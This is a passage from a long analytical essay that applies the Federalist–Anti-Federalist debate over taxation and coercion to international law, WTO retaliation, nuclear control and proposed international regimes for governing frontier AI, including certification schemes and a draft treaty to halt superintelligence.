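His precedent was the English Court of Exchequer, which was created mainly to recover debts owed to the king. To sue there, a private creditor claimed that he owed the king money and was less able to pay it because the defendant had not paid him. The court came to accept this claim without asking if it was true, so anyone could sue there over an ordinary debt. Parliament had passed statutes confining the court to royal business, but they did not stop this. The example shows how a narrow remit can expand without anyone formally changing it, but it shows less about the harm that results, because the Exchequer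 took cases from the king's other courts and not from a separate government.

In *Brutus XII (Part 1)*, Brutus argued that court rulings would enlarge the power of Congress, even though no court could order it to pass a law. Congress would avoid laws that judges would refuse to enforce, but each ruling that read its powers broadly would set a new limit, and Congress would legislate up to that limit whenever that was useful.

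*Brutus, no. 15* makes the argument most relevant to authority over individuals. Most constitutional rulings, Brutus wrote, would arise from disputes between private persons, which the public would not follow. Each decision would become the precedent for the next, and federal power would grow "by insensible degrees" before most people had heard of it. A state legislature has to debate an order from the union, so everyone can see that the union has claimed a power, but no legislature has to act when the union decides a case between a merchant and his creditor. Direct authority would therefore give a state fewer occasions to notice that it should resist.

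In *Federalist 39* Madison conceded that the court with the final say on the boundary between the state and general governments would belong to the general government. He replied that the court was to decide impartially, and that without some such court the parties would settle their disputes by force. The first point only restates what everyone hoped for. The second is strong, because if each state judged the boundary for itself, thirteen governments would again be reviewing the union's laws.

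Brutus proposed to let Congress make the final interpretation of the Constitution, because voters could remove its members if they went too far. This is hard to reconcile with his first essay, which predicted that Congress would destroy the states because everyone with power tries to increase it. If elections could restrain Congress in 1788 when it interpreted the Constitution, they could also restrain it when it taxed. He would have had a better case if he had proposed a court whose members the states helped choose.

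### Unlimited means for a limited list

The Federalists gave two accounts of how limited the new government would be. In *Federalist 45* Madison called its powers "few and defined" and those left to the states "numerous and indefinite". But Hamilton had written in *Federalist 23* that the powers needed for the common defence, to raise, direct and pay for armies and fleets, "ought to exist without limitation", because nobody can foresee every danger or what it will take to meet it. He allowed that people could debate whether a union should be responsible for defence, but argued that if they made it responsible, they had to grant it every means to that end. He concluded that opponents who distrusted the new government should criticise its structure rather than the extent of its powers.

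The two essays are consistent with each other. A government can have a short list of subjects and full power over each, and Hamilton himself wrote that a compound government should divide the subjects and give each side ample authority over its own. This works for a subject such as the post, which needs little from the rest of public life. But defence may need anything, and above all it needs money, which comes from taxes on land, trade, houses and cider. If one subject on a short list lets the government tax everything without limit, the shortness of the list is not much protection.

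Madison's version also depended on a forecast. He expected federal activity to be greatest in times of war and danger, and thought such times would be a small share of the whole. If danger is common, or if the government can declare that it exists, federal activity is large by his own account. Hamilton argued for unlimited means on the ground that the dangers are "infinite", which required that nobody could know danger would be rare, as Madison's reassurance assumed.

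Brutus answered Hamilton within days and accepted his principle that means should match ends, but argued that the states had ends too. They had to punish murder and theft, run the courts and pay their own debts, and these duties mattered at least as much to ordinary happiness as defence against foreigners. By Hamilton's own rule, the states deserved a secure revenue, which they could not have if the union had a claim on every source. It is hard to see how Hamilton could reject this argument without giving up the rule.

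Brutus also argued that the needs of defence could be estimated. America had no powerful neighbour, and a European army would have to cross the Atlantic. He added that Congress had asked for limited taxes in 1781, in the middle of a war, and again in 1783, and that nobody then thought it needed unlimited power. The argument from 1781 is weak, because Congress may have asked only for what it thought the states would grant, and it did not get even that.

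He wanted to divide the sources of revenue, giving the union taxes on imports and leaving the states taxes on things inside the country. Import duties need only a few officers in a few ports, and there is a limit to how high they can go before merchants stop importing or start smuggling. He was willing to give the union other defined sources, such as a capped duty on exports. Hamilton replied in *The Federalist 30* that import duties would not cover even the union's present needs once it began to pay off its debts properly, and that nobody could calculate its future needs. Neither man offered figures that settle whether import duties would have been enough.

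### Which government the people would defend

Madison's last defence was political. In *Federalist 46* he argued that people would feel closer to their states than to the union, and that a federal attempt to seize state powers would alarm all the states at once. He even considered a war between the federal government and the states. He estimated that the country could support an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, which would face a militia of nearly half a million under officers loyal to the states.

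This is a good answer to a sudden seizure of power, but Brutus had mostly predicted a gradual one, with no moment when anyone would call out a militia. The Federal Farmer added that the states would have no lawful way to stop a harmful act of Congress before it reached the people. Like any citizen, they could complain and petition, and in extreme cases resist by force. If the safeguard against a growing union is civil war, direct authority over individuals only postpones the war that Hamilton wanted to avoid.

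Madison also held that if the people came to prefer the federal government because it governed better, they should be free to give it more of their trust. Brutus described nearly the same event as a danger, in which ambitious men would convince taxpayers that state governments were a useless expense. Whether this is usurpation or a people changing its mind depends on whether the states are valuable in themselves or only as a means to good government. The Anti-Federalists valued them in themselves because they thought a legislature for so large a country could not truly represent its people, so moving power to the centre would take it away from the people even if they had approved.

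### Asking the state first

Several opponents offered a compromise that accepted Hamilton's main point. Congress would first send each state a requisition, and federal collectors would enter only if the state failed to pay. Congress could then tax that state's citizens for the unpaid share, with interest. The final sanction would therefore fall on individuals through ordinary law, and no army would have to march on a state.

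Luther Martin had proposed this at the Convention. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 71*, he would have preferred to leave direct taxes to the states alone, but on 21 August 1787 he moved to allow federal collection where a state failed to meet a requisition. Only New Jersey voted for it. The Federal Farmer defended a similar plan in January 1788, adding that legislatures representing a majority of the people should be able to cancel a requisition or a federal excise at their next session. By the end of July, the ratifying conventions of Massachusetts, South Carolina, New Hampshire, Virginia and New York had all recommended some form of the plan. Massachusetts set the interest at six per cent a year. Under Virginia's version, Congress would first announce the tax and each state's share, and would not collect it in any state that passed an effective law to raise the money itself.

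Suppose Congress needs 1,000,000 dollars beyond its import duties, and one state's share is 150,000. By the due date the state has sent 90,000. Eighteen months later, Congress sends collectors for the other 60,000 plus 5,400 in interest, at six per cent a year. The state's taxpayers owe 65,400 dollars, or about 1.31 dollars for each of its 50,000 taxable households. If the state had paid on time, its taxpayers would have owed the same 150,000 dollars as under a direct federal tax, because the Constitution already divided direct taxes among the states by population. The plan would have changed who collected the money and who chose what to tax.

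The example also shows two flaws in the plan. A state that borrows at eight per cent would save 1,800 dollars by owing Congress the 60,000 dollars at six per cent for eighteen months instead. The penalty would also fall on all the state's taxpayers, including those who had already paid their state tax in full, and not on the legislators who failed to pay. George Mason had condemned military coercion for punishing the innocent with the guilty, and this plan would do the same, though much more gently.

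The Federal Farmer argued that requisitions deserved a second chance because they had worked better than people said. By his count, Congress had required about 36 million dollars in ten years, including bounties for recruits, and the states had paid about 24 million. He blamed part of the shortfall on the collapse of paper money. But his figures combine years of war and peace, so they do not show that the states would pay reliably without an enemy in the country, and he admitted that the states had fallen behind since the war ended.

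Hamilton's objections to requisitions in *Federalist 30* concerned a system of import duties supplemented by requests to the states, in which Congress could not tax the citizens of a state that refused. He thought that when a war came, Congress would have no dependable way to raise new money, would spend the funds it had set aside for its creditors, and would ruin its credit just when it needed loans. A power to tax citizens when their state defaulted would solve much of this problem, since lenders could rely on the taxpayers rather than the legislatures. But the money could still arrive late. In the example, Congress waits eighteen months for 60,000 dollars, and if the legislatures could also cancel the requisition at their next session, Congress would not know for months whether it had a tax at all.

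His other objection, that requisitions cause quarrels, becomes stronger under the compromise. A state's legislature might formally reject a tax as unjust, and federal collectors would then come to take it, with interest, from taxpayers whose own representatives had just told them they should not pay. Hamilton expected direct laws to make such open resistance rare. Collectors would also be hard to find. The plan was meant to spare the country a permanent body of federal tax officers, so Congress would have to recruit them in the middle of a dispute or borrow them from the state that had refused.

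Madison drafted the amendments that became the Bill of Rights but left this one out. Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina proposed it in the House of Representatives in August 1789, and the House rejected it by 39 votes to 9.

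## The case for binding states and enforcing by exclusion

The amendment that the House rejected in 1789 would still have ended with federal collectors taking money from individuals. Another way to answer Hamilton is to keep addressing rules to governments and punish a government that breaks them by cutting it off from something it wants. Hamilton counted only two sanctions, courts and armies, and exclusion is a third. Much of modern international law relies on it, and so do two detailed proposals for governing AI.

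### Enforcement without police

In *Outcasting*, the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) developed a theory of this sanction, which they named outcasting and which denies those who break a rule the benefits of social cooperation and membership. They were answering the old objection that international law is not really law because it has no police. In a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting* (2011), they argued that a legal system can enforce its rules without officials of its own who use or threaten physical force.

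Their historical cases are medieval Iceland and the law of the Catholic Church. Iceland had courts and a law-making assembly but no king and no police. When a court declared a man a full outlaw, nobody could lawfully feed him, shelter him or carry him abroad. The Church excommunicated offenders, which barred them from the sacraments and in principle from the company of other Christians. Iceland is a slightly awkward example, because anyone could also kill a full outlaw without penalty, so people obeyed the courts partly from fear of violence.

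International bodies mostly leave the exclusion to their members. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments agree to limit their tariffs and other trade barriers, and one government can bring a complaint against another before a panel. If the panel upholds the complaint and the losing government still does not change its policy, the members authorise the complaining government to raise tariffs against the offender, up to the value of the trade the complaining government has lost. The WTO itself does not fine the offender.

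In the 1990s the European Union let in bananas from former European colonies on easier terms than bananas from Latin America, many of which American companies sold. The United States and several Latin American countries challenged this at the WTO and won in 1997. The EU revised its rules, but the WTO ruled against those too. In April 1999 the WTO's members authorised the United States to retaliate against 191.4 million dollars of trade a year, and the United States put duties of 100 per cent on European goods such as handbags, bed linen and batteries. It lifted the duties in 2001 after the EU agreed to change its rules.

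The United States could impose this penalty without sending anyone into Europe. Its customs officers collected the duties from American importers in its own ports, and an ordinary court could have dealt with an importer who refused to pay. The coercion still fell on individuals through officers and courts, as Hamilton thought it should, but those individuals lived in the country imposing the penalty. Exclusion therefore avoids his choice between the magistrate and the army.

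Exclusion has drawbacks that the delegates of 1787 would have recognised. European handbag makers had no say over bananas, so George Mason's complaint about punishing the innocent applies, though losing sales is much milder than being invaded. It also works better for large economies. In May 2000 the WTO's members authorised Ecuador, a leading banana exporter, to retaliate over the same banana rules for up to 201.6 million dollars a year. Ecuador never did, probably because more expensive European imports would have hurt Ecuadorians far more than Europeans. Madison had warned the small states that coercion would be a cobweb that caught only the weak, and this is largely true of tariffs.

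A government can escape a penalty by blocking the ruling that the penalty depends on. In December 2019 the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments, and from then on a government that lost a case could stall it by appealing.

*The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011), a reply on the same blog, Opinio Juris, asked whether the theory is limited by its assumption that state sovereignty is still the foundation of international law. This matters for rules about companies because outcasting between states treats the state as both the party that cooperates and the party that is excluded, so it reaches a firm only through the firm's government.

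### Why governments break their promises

Exclusion makes sense against a government that has chosen to break a rule. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that such governments are rarer than people suppose. Treaties are voluntary, so a government seldom signs one that works against its interests. Once it has signed, its officials tend to treat compliance as normal, because it would take too much work to reconsider every obligation each time.

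On this view most breaches have innocent explanations. The treaty may be vague, so that the parties honestly read it differently. The government may lack the money, staff or control over its territory to do what it promised. For example, a country that has agreed to cut a pollutant may have no inspectors to find the factories that emit it. Or the change may take longer than the treaty allowed. The remedy, which scholars call management, is regular reporting, technical and financial help, clarification of disputed terms, and persistent questioning of governments that fall behind.

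Roger Sherman offered a similar diagnosis at the Convention, blaming the failed requisitions on unsettled accounts and an unusable rule for setting quotas. Hamilton wanted to give up on requisitions because it was hard to tell whether a state was unable or unwilling to comply, but a manager would try to find out which it was. However, the managerial view does not explain New Jersey's refusal well, since the legislature fully understood the requisition and voted to refuse it.

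Chayes and Chayes thought that nobody could verify the general level of compliance empirically, so they did not claim to have proved that governments usually comply. They treated "nations generally keep their agreements" and "nations break them whenever it pays" as rival starting assumptions for research. This is candid, but it gives them little to say to someone who starts from the other assumption. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe, is a hard case for their side, though it is only one treaty. Its wording was clear, its parties did not dispute what it meant, and they had enough time to meet their limits. Yet some of them failed to comply, and governments with more capacity did no better than the rest.

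Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson's *Law for States* (2009) compares international law with constitutional law, which also binds governments without a stronger force to make them obey. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78* that judges have neither force nor will and depend on the executive to carry out their judgments. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, he returned them at once, although he commanded the army and the Court had no force of its own. If law can bind a government at home, the lack of a world police force does not show that law between states is empty.

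Goldsmith and Levinson concluded that constitutional and international law share the same weaknesses, so anyone who doubts one should doubt the other. Their argument can therefore lower a reader's opinion of constitutions as easily as it can raise the reader's opinion of treaties. The two kinds of law also differ in practice. A president who defied the Supreme Court would have to rely on officials, soldiers and voters who regard its rulings as their own law, and some of them would refuse to go along, whereas a government that ignores a foreign tribunal may gain votes by doing so. Hamilton's case for expecting little open resistance also depended on people regarding the law as their own.

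### Easy treaties and demanding ones

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the main objection to the managerial view in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that governments mostly comply with treaties and that punishment plays little part, but they thought this was because most treaties require governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called the size of the change a treaty requires its "depth", and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

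Suppose a government would gain 2 million dollars by cheating on a small tariff cut before its partner notices, and would lose 3 million when the partner abandons the agreement. It has no reason to cheat, so the agreement needs no court or sanction. If the two countries cut their tariffs much further, the gain from cheating might rise to 40 million and the loss from a collapse to 30 million. The deeper agreement will then last only if the partner can inflict at least another 10 million of harm. A scholar who studied only the shallow agreement would find perfect compliance and no punishment, and might wrongly conclude that punishment is unnecessary.

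Downs and his co-authors found support in arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some had no formal penalties, but they held partly because each side expected the other to retaliate against a dramatic breach. Trade also fits the argument. Under the agreement that preceded the WTO, a government could block a ruling against itself, but governments gave up that veto in 1995, when they took on wider commitments.

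Ronald Mitchell's study of oil pollution from ships, *Regime Design Matters* (1994), partly supports both sides. Treaties had long limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but crews widely ignored the limits because they were unlikely to be caught. Later rules required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and owners complied almost without exception. Missing tanks are easy to see, which fits the managerial advice to make breaches visible. But a tanker without the tanks also had trouble getting the papers it needed to trade, and ports could detain it. Inspectors would have achieved much less without that threat of exclusion.

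One reply to Downs and his co-authors is that depth is as hard to verify as compliance, because measuring it requires knowing what a government would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and those that intend to change a great deal may be the most willing to accept enforcement. If so, enforcement and depth will appear together even where enforcement has little effect.

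The stronger reply is that a threat cannot make a government do what it is unable to do. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop producing ozone-damaging chemicals by the treaty's deadline. The other parties helped arrange money to close the factories and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals in the meantime. This combination was sensible, and it suggests that the two schools disagree mainly about whether governments more often break treaties because they are unable to comply or because they are tempted not to. Temptation is likely to matter much more than incapacity for a rule that stops a rich country's most valuable companies from building something.

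### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a regime for AI that relies on exclusion. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. Under this system, called jurisdictional certification, the organisation would certify countries that had put the standards into their own law and were able to enforce them, and each country would regulate its own firms. The regime would not cover military and intelligence systems, because arms control is slow and private firms were doing most of the leading work.

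Trager and colleagues sketched one version of the standards, under which a country would have to require several kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or deploy a model above a compute threshold, for example 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations chips perform in training. It would have to tell its national regulator beforehand about its data, training methods and hardware. A firm that trains such models would also need a licence, as would the operator of a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The operator could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer.

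Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggested that a country might have to write these bans into its own law to get a certificate. Ecuador's decision not to retaliate shows why this could help. When retaliation is optional, each government is tempted to leave it to others. Under this rule, a government would enforce the bans unless it changed its law and gave up its certificate. Trager and colleagues thought this would make the agreement more robust, but that launching it would probably take more political will. The departure of a key country could also set off a cascade that ended the agreement or reduced it to the weaker version, in which countries are only asked to enforce the bans.

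The idea comes from industries where something like it exists. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments against the same standards and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that do not meet International Maritime Organization standards. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

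Trager and colleagues gave figures for two of these. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded the aviation body, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown several thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The aviation figure proves little, since aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly. The financial figure shows that a threat to a country's reputation and banking can change its laws. But Downs would also have asked whether money laundering fell, and Trager and colleagues conceded that this is hard to measure.

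A 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, provides better support. Trager and colleagues cite its finding that agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. This favours exclusion over management alone, though governments may accept such provisions only where they already want the result.

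The main reason for not certifying firms is secrecy. An inspector who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety could learn how to build its models, and the developer's government would fear that the inspector might pass this on to a rival. Scholars believe some countries used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to acquire secrets in this way. If national regulators inspect firms, the most sensitive details stay within the country. Trager and colleagues also expected national regulators to respond faster than an international body that had to refer each violation to the UN Security Council. The organisation could inspect firms on request for a small country without expert regulators, but the country would still impose any legal penalty.

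The drawback of this arrangement is that the regulator closest to a developer works for the government with the most to gain from the developer's success. The organisation could notice that a country had no licensing law, but would find it much harder to notice that a regulator had quietly approved one dangerous model. Under the proposal, the organisation could track the location and ownership of specialised chips, which would give it some independent evidence.

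Import bans also suit aircraft better than software. An airliner has to land somewhere, but a company can copy a model across a border in minutes, and a machine part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other part. Trager and colleagues accepted that export controls would have to change to handle software. They thought import bans could be lawful under WTO rules, which allow trade restrictions for safety and security, if the bans reduced the danger and no reasonably available alternative restricted trade less.

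Their most serious difficulty is political. The great powers all want safe airliners, but they compete over AI. An American or Chinese government that lost its certificate would still have its own developers, and other countries would have to give up its AI products to punish it. Governments have not moved far towards the scheme. When the proposal appeared, the UN secretary-general was setting up a High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. In its final report of September 2024, the body declined to recommend an international AI agency at that stage.

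### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, think that standards would not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that nobody knows how to give human values to a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, so an international body could not write a standard for building one safely. The paper therefore sets out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

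The duties fall on "each Party". Under Article IV, each government promises not to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP and not to let anyone in its territory do so. Developers would need approval for each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could train without restriction below 10^22. Trager and colleagues had used 10^24 FLOP two years earlier as an example of where licensing might begin. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier of the time, which had used about 3 × 10^24.

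Each government would also have to bring every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Governments would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and would normally exclude countries outside the treaty by refusing to sell them AI chips. This exclusion would hurt most countries badly because the supply chain depends on so few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them. China is building its own supply chain, so it has less to fear from exclusion.

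The treaty's Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A technical body under a Director-General would handle the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

The draft treaty is something of a hybrid, because it formally binds governments but would let international officials make decisions about a single firm's project. A training run above 10^22 FLOP could start only after inspectors from the United States and China, present at the facility, had each approved it in writing. An American company working in California would therefore need a Chinese official's signature. The technical body could later order the company to pause. The host government would still have to let the inspectors in and make the company obey.

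A government that suspected another of a breach would notify it, and the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then order an inspection of a suspected site, and the country would have to grant access within 24 hours. If the Council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. After that, governments could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, these would be a last resort, after trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A government could take them against any country, including one that had never joined, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

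North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it stop. Scher and colleagues go this far because they think one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so a penalty that usually works is not good enough. Given that premise, their conclusion is hard to avoid. It is also Hamilton's, since the draft relies on exclusion while exclusion works and then turns to the coercion of arms.

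The procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Council needs consensus to order an inspection or find a breach, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and its own inspectors at declared sites, and could take Protective Actions without the Council's permission, but that would mean one nuclear power attacking another's data centres. The treaty would hold between them mainly because both wanted it or because each feared the other.

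### Can a treaty fix its terms in advance?

Hamilton made an exception for leagues whose treaties settle every detail beforehand, and some arms treaties come close to this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships each navy had to scrap. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP looks similar, since it sets a single numerical limit.

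A kiloton produces the same explosion in any year, but a given amount of computation produces a more capable model as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^24 at the start. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the draft leaves outside declared facilities, could complete the smaller run in about nine days, so the treaty's unchanged limit would no longer prevent much.

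The parties could write a schedule into the treaty so that the threshold automatically fell to a third of its previous level each year, with no new decision needed. This would be the closest an AI treaty could come to Hamilton's exception, and it might be worth trying. But progress is uneven. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years' progress in one step. A fixed schedule would be too loose after such a discovery and needlessly strict in a slow year. It also would not cover a method that raised capability with little training.

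The draft bans the research to keep the compute threshold meaningful. But this only moves the discretion to a division of the technical body, which would decide which research counts as a step towards superintelligence and could revise the definitions as conditions change. The Director-General could also change the compute thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. He could also allow particular runs above 10^24 FLOP, for medical technology for example, if he judged them safe and neither Council member objected.

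Trager and colleagues wanted the organisation to revise its standards quickly, and noted that regulators would have to adjust the FLOP trigger as algorithms improved. So both designs create what Hamilton called discretionary superintendence, and his argument implies that member governments would start to default on their obligations.

But Hamilton's argument also requires that a legislature be able to defeat each new order by doing nothing, as it could with requisitions. A modern statute can prevent this by referring to the current version of an outside standard. China's aviation law recognises foreign pilots' licences if the requirements for them at least match the minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. When the organisation raises a standard, the Chinese legislature does not have to vote again. A country could ban training above "the current threshold" in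 the same way. Its legislature would then have to act openly to escape a new threshold, which Hamilton thought governments were much less willing to do.

The device would not stop a national regulator from enforcing the new threshold lazily, and some constitutions limit how much law-making power a legislature can hand to a foreign body. The device also makes the question of who sets the standard more important. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the whole treaty if they both agreed. The other parties could recommend changes but not vote on them. An objecting country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters. If the remaining parties later had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence, they could still bomb its data centres.

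## The case for a limited world authority that acts directly on firms

Under the MIRI draft, the last resort is for governments to attack other governments, which is how Hamilton said leagues end. His remedy was to govern individuals directly instead of governing through their governments. From the late 1930s, writers now called world federalists proposed the same remedy for nations. Most of them wanted the common government to handle only a few subjects.

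### Hamilton's remedy applied to nations

Clarence Streit reported on the League of Nations from Geneva for the *New York Times* and watched it fail to stop Japan in Manchuria and Italy in Ethiopia. In *Union Now* (1939) he blamed the League's design, using *The Federalist*'s argument against unions whose members are governments. He wanted fifteen democracies, including the United States, Britain and France, to form a federal union with powers over citizenship, defence, trade, money and communications. These powers were few, but they included defence, for which Hamilton had argued that a union's means should be unlimited.

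Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, argued more broadly in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945) that clans, cities and nations fight each other while each is sovereign, and stop when they come under a common law. In October 1945 Albert Einstein, Thomas Mann and others recommended the book in an open letter that compared the new United Nations Charter to the Articles of Confederation. Reves's rule is too simple, since people under one sovereign also fight civil wars.

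Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher, was more cautious. In *Peace Through Law* (1944) he wrote that a world federal state could come only after cultural differences had levelled out over a long period. He proposed to begin with an international court that could hear any dispute between states, and to make individuals answer for starting illegal wars. Kelsen considered reprisals and war a mark of primitive law, like the blood feud, because they punish a whole population for what its rulers did. George Mason had objected to military coercion for the same reason.

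The Nuremberg tribunal tried German leaders as individuals in 1945 and 1946, but it could do so only because the Allied armies had already conquered Germany. Holding individuals responsible made the punishment fairer, but it did not remove the need for a war.

The most detailed federalist plan is *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), in which two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, rewrote the UN Charter article by article. They limited the new body to disarmament and the prevention of war. Nations would keep only internal police, inspectors would verify this, and UN courts would try individuals who broke the rules. The plan also kept sanctions against whole nations in reserve. The body would have several hundred thousand soldiers of its own and revenue of up to about two per cent of world output. It would have authority over far fewer subjects than the government Streit proposed,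 but it would need the strongest army on earth to disarm everyone else.

### Does law need a community first?

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, replied to the world federalists in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that a government can do little to hold a community together. Police can deal with a few people who defy the law but not with a large part of the population, so most people must already accept the law as theirs. He thought the federalists had misread 1787. The Americans who adopted the Constitution had already fought a war together and thought of themselves as one people, which is why they could speak of making their union "more perfect".

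He also doubted that fear of the atomic bomb would unite peoples the way a shared past does. He wrote that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had united because they feared each other.

Later writers have repeated the point. In *Why Federalism*, an essay for the Streit Council, which promotes Streit's ideas, Studebaker reports two objections from political scientists. Daniel Elazar holds that peoples without a federal political culture will lack the will to federate, and William Scheuerman that a supranational state needs a supranational society. Studebaker replies that the political order comes first, because people trust strangers once it makes agreements with them safe. Federalists who wait for a world society, he argues, will wait indefinitely. He adds that trade without common government is making people more nationalist.

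Governments have used schools, armies and roads to make nations out of people who had little in common, but usually after conquering them. This history supports Studebaker's argument about what political order can do, but it weakens his hope that people would choose it freely.

Niebuhr was attacking a government for the whole world, and his argument is somewhat weaker against a body that deals with a few dozen companies. A villager in Peru need not feel loyal to an AI regulator for it to work. The people whose loyalty matters are the companies' staff, the judges and police where they operate, and the voters who could reward a government for shielding the companies. But if American voters thought a foreign body was holding back an American company for China's benefit, Niebuhr's objection would apply in full.

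### The authority that would have owned the dangerous plants

In 1946 the American government came close to adopting a narrow version of the federalist remedy. Secretary of State James Byrnes had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, for a policy on atomic energy, and the committee appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three industrial executives. Their paper, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

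The consultants rejected a treaty in which each nation would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors into its atomic plants. Plants that make fuel for power stations and plants that make explosive for bombs do mostly the same work, so an inspector would have to detect a change of intention or a small theft. If a plant handled 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its accounts were accurate to one per cent, ten kilograms could disappear without showing up in the accounts, which is more than the six or so in the Nagasaki bomb.

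The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also argued that good inspectors would be hard to recruit. An inspector would have to know as much as the engineers he was checking, and few people that good would spend a career checking other people's work. People everywhere would resent strangers who searched factories and questioned staff. Meanwhile each nation would keep its own atomic industry and would want to be ahead if the treaty collapsed, so it would suspect the others of preparing for that.

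The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from nations altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and own and run the plants that turned them into material for bombs. It would do research on atomic explosives, because otherwise it might not recognise a new way of making them. It would license nations and private firms to do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine or running small reactors on fuel that the Authority had made hard to use in a bomb.

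If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a breach, so an inspector does not have to prove the owner's intent or audit his books. The consultants also expected the Authority to attract better staff than a police force could, because its engineers would be building things.

The Authority's plants would still be on national territory, and a host government could seize one by force. The consultants accepted this, but proposed spreading the plants among several countries so that no government would gain a large lead by seizing those on its territory. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, and other nations would have time to respond before the first bomb was ready.

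Hamilton's contrast between omission and open resistance applies here. Like a legislature that ignored a requisition, a government can quietly divert ten kilograms from its own plant and deny it, but it would have to take over an international plant openly.

Hamilton expected a state's own judges and citizens to refuse to support open defiance, so the defiance would usually collapse from within. The consultants relied instead on other governments, which would have to arm themselves or fight. Their plan made the coercion of arms less likely to be needed but did not replace it, and it left out the question of punishment.

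The consultants wrongly assumed that the Authority could "denature" both uranium and plutonium, making them unusable in bombs. Denaturing works reasonably well for uranium, which a country would have to enrich again, but not for plutonium. The plan also needed inspectors after all, to look for secret mines and plants, which meant letting foreigners travel across the Soviet Union.

### What Baruch added

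President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought it needed penalties, and on 14 June 1946 he proposed "condign punishments" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. The Security Council would impose them, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

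Acheson thought the penalties added nothing useful. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would decide whether to fight regardless of its terms. He was probably right, and the clause also did harm by making the Soviet Union's loss of its veto the main point of dispute. But Baruch had seen a real gap, since a warning would protect nobody unless somebody acted on it.

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He wanted nations to ban the bomb first, destroy existing bombs within three months and pass laws to punish their own citizens who broke the ban. In Hamilton's terms this was legislation for states, with the added difficulty that only the United States had bombs to destroy. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a version of the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in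 the Security Council in 1948 and tested a bomb in August 1949.

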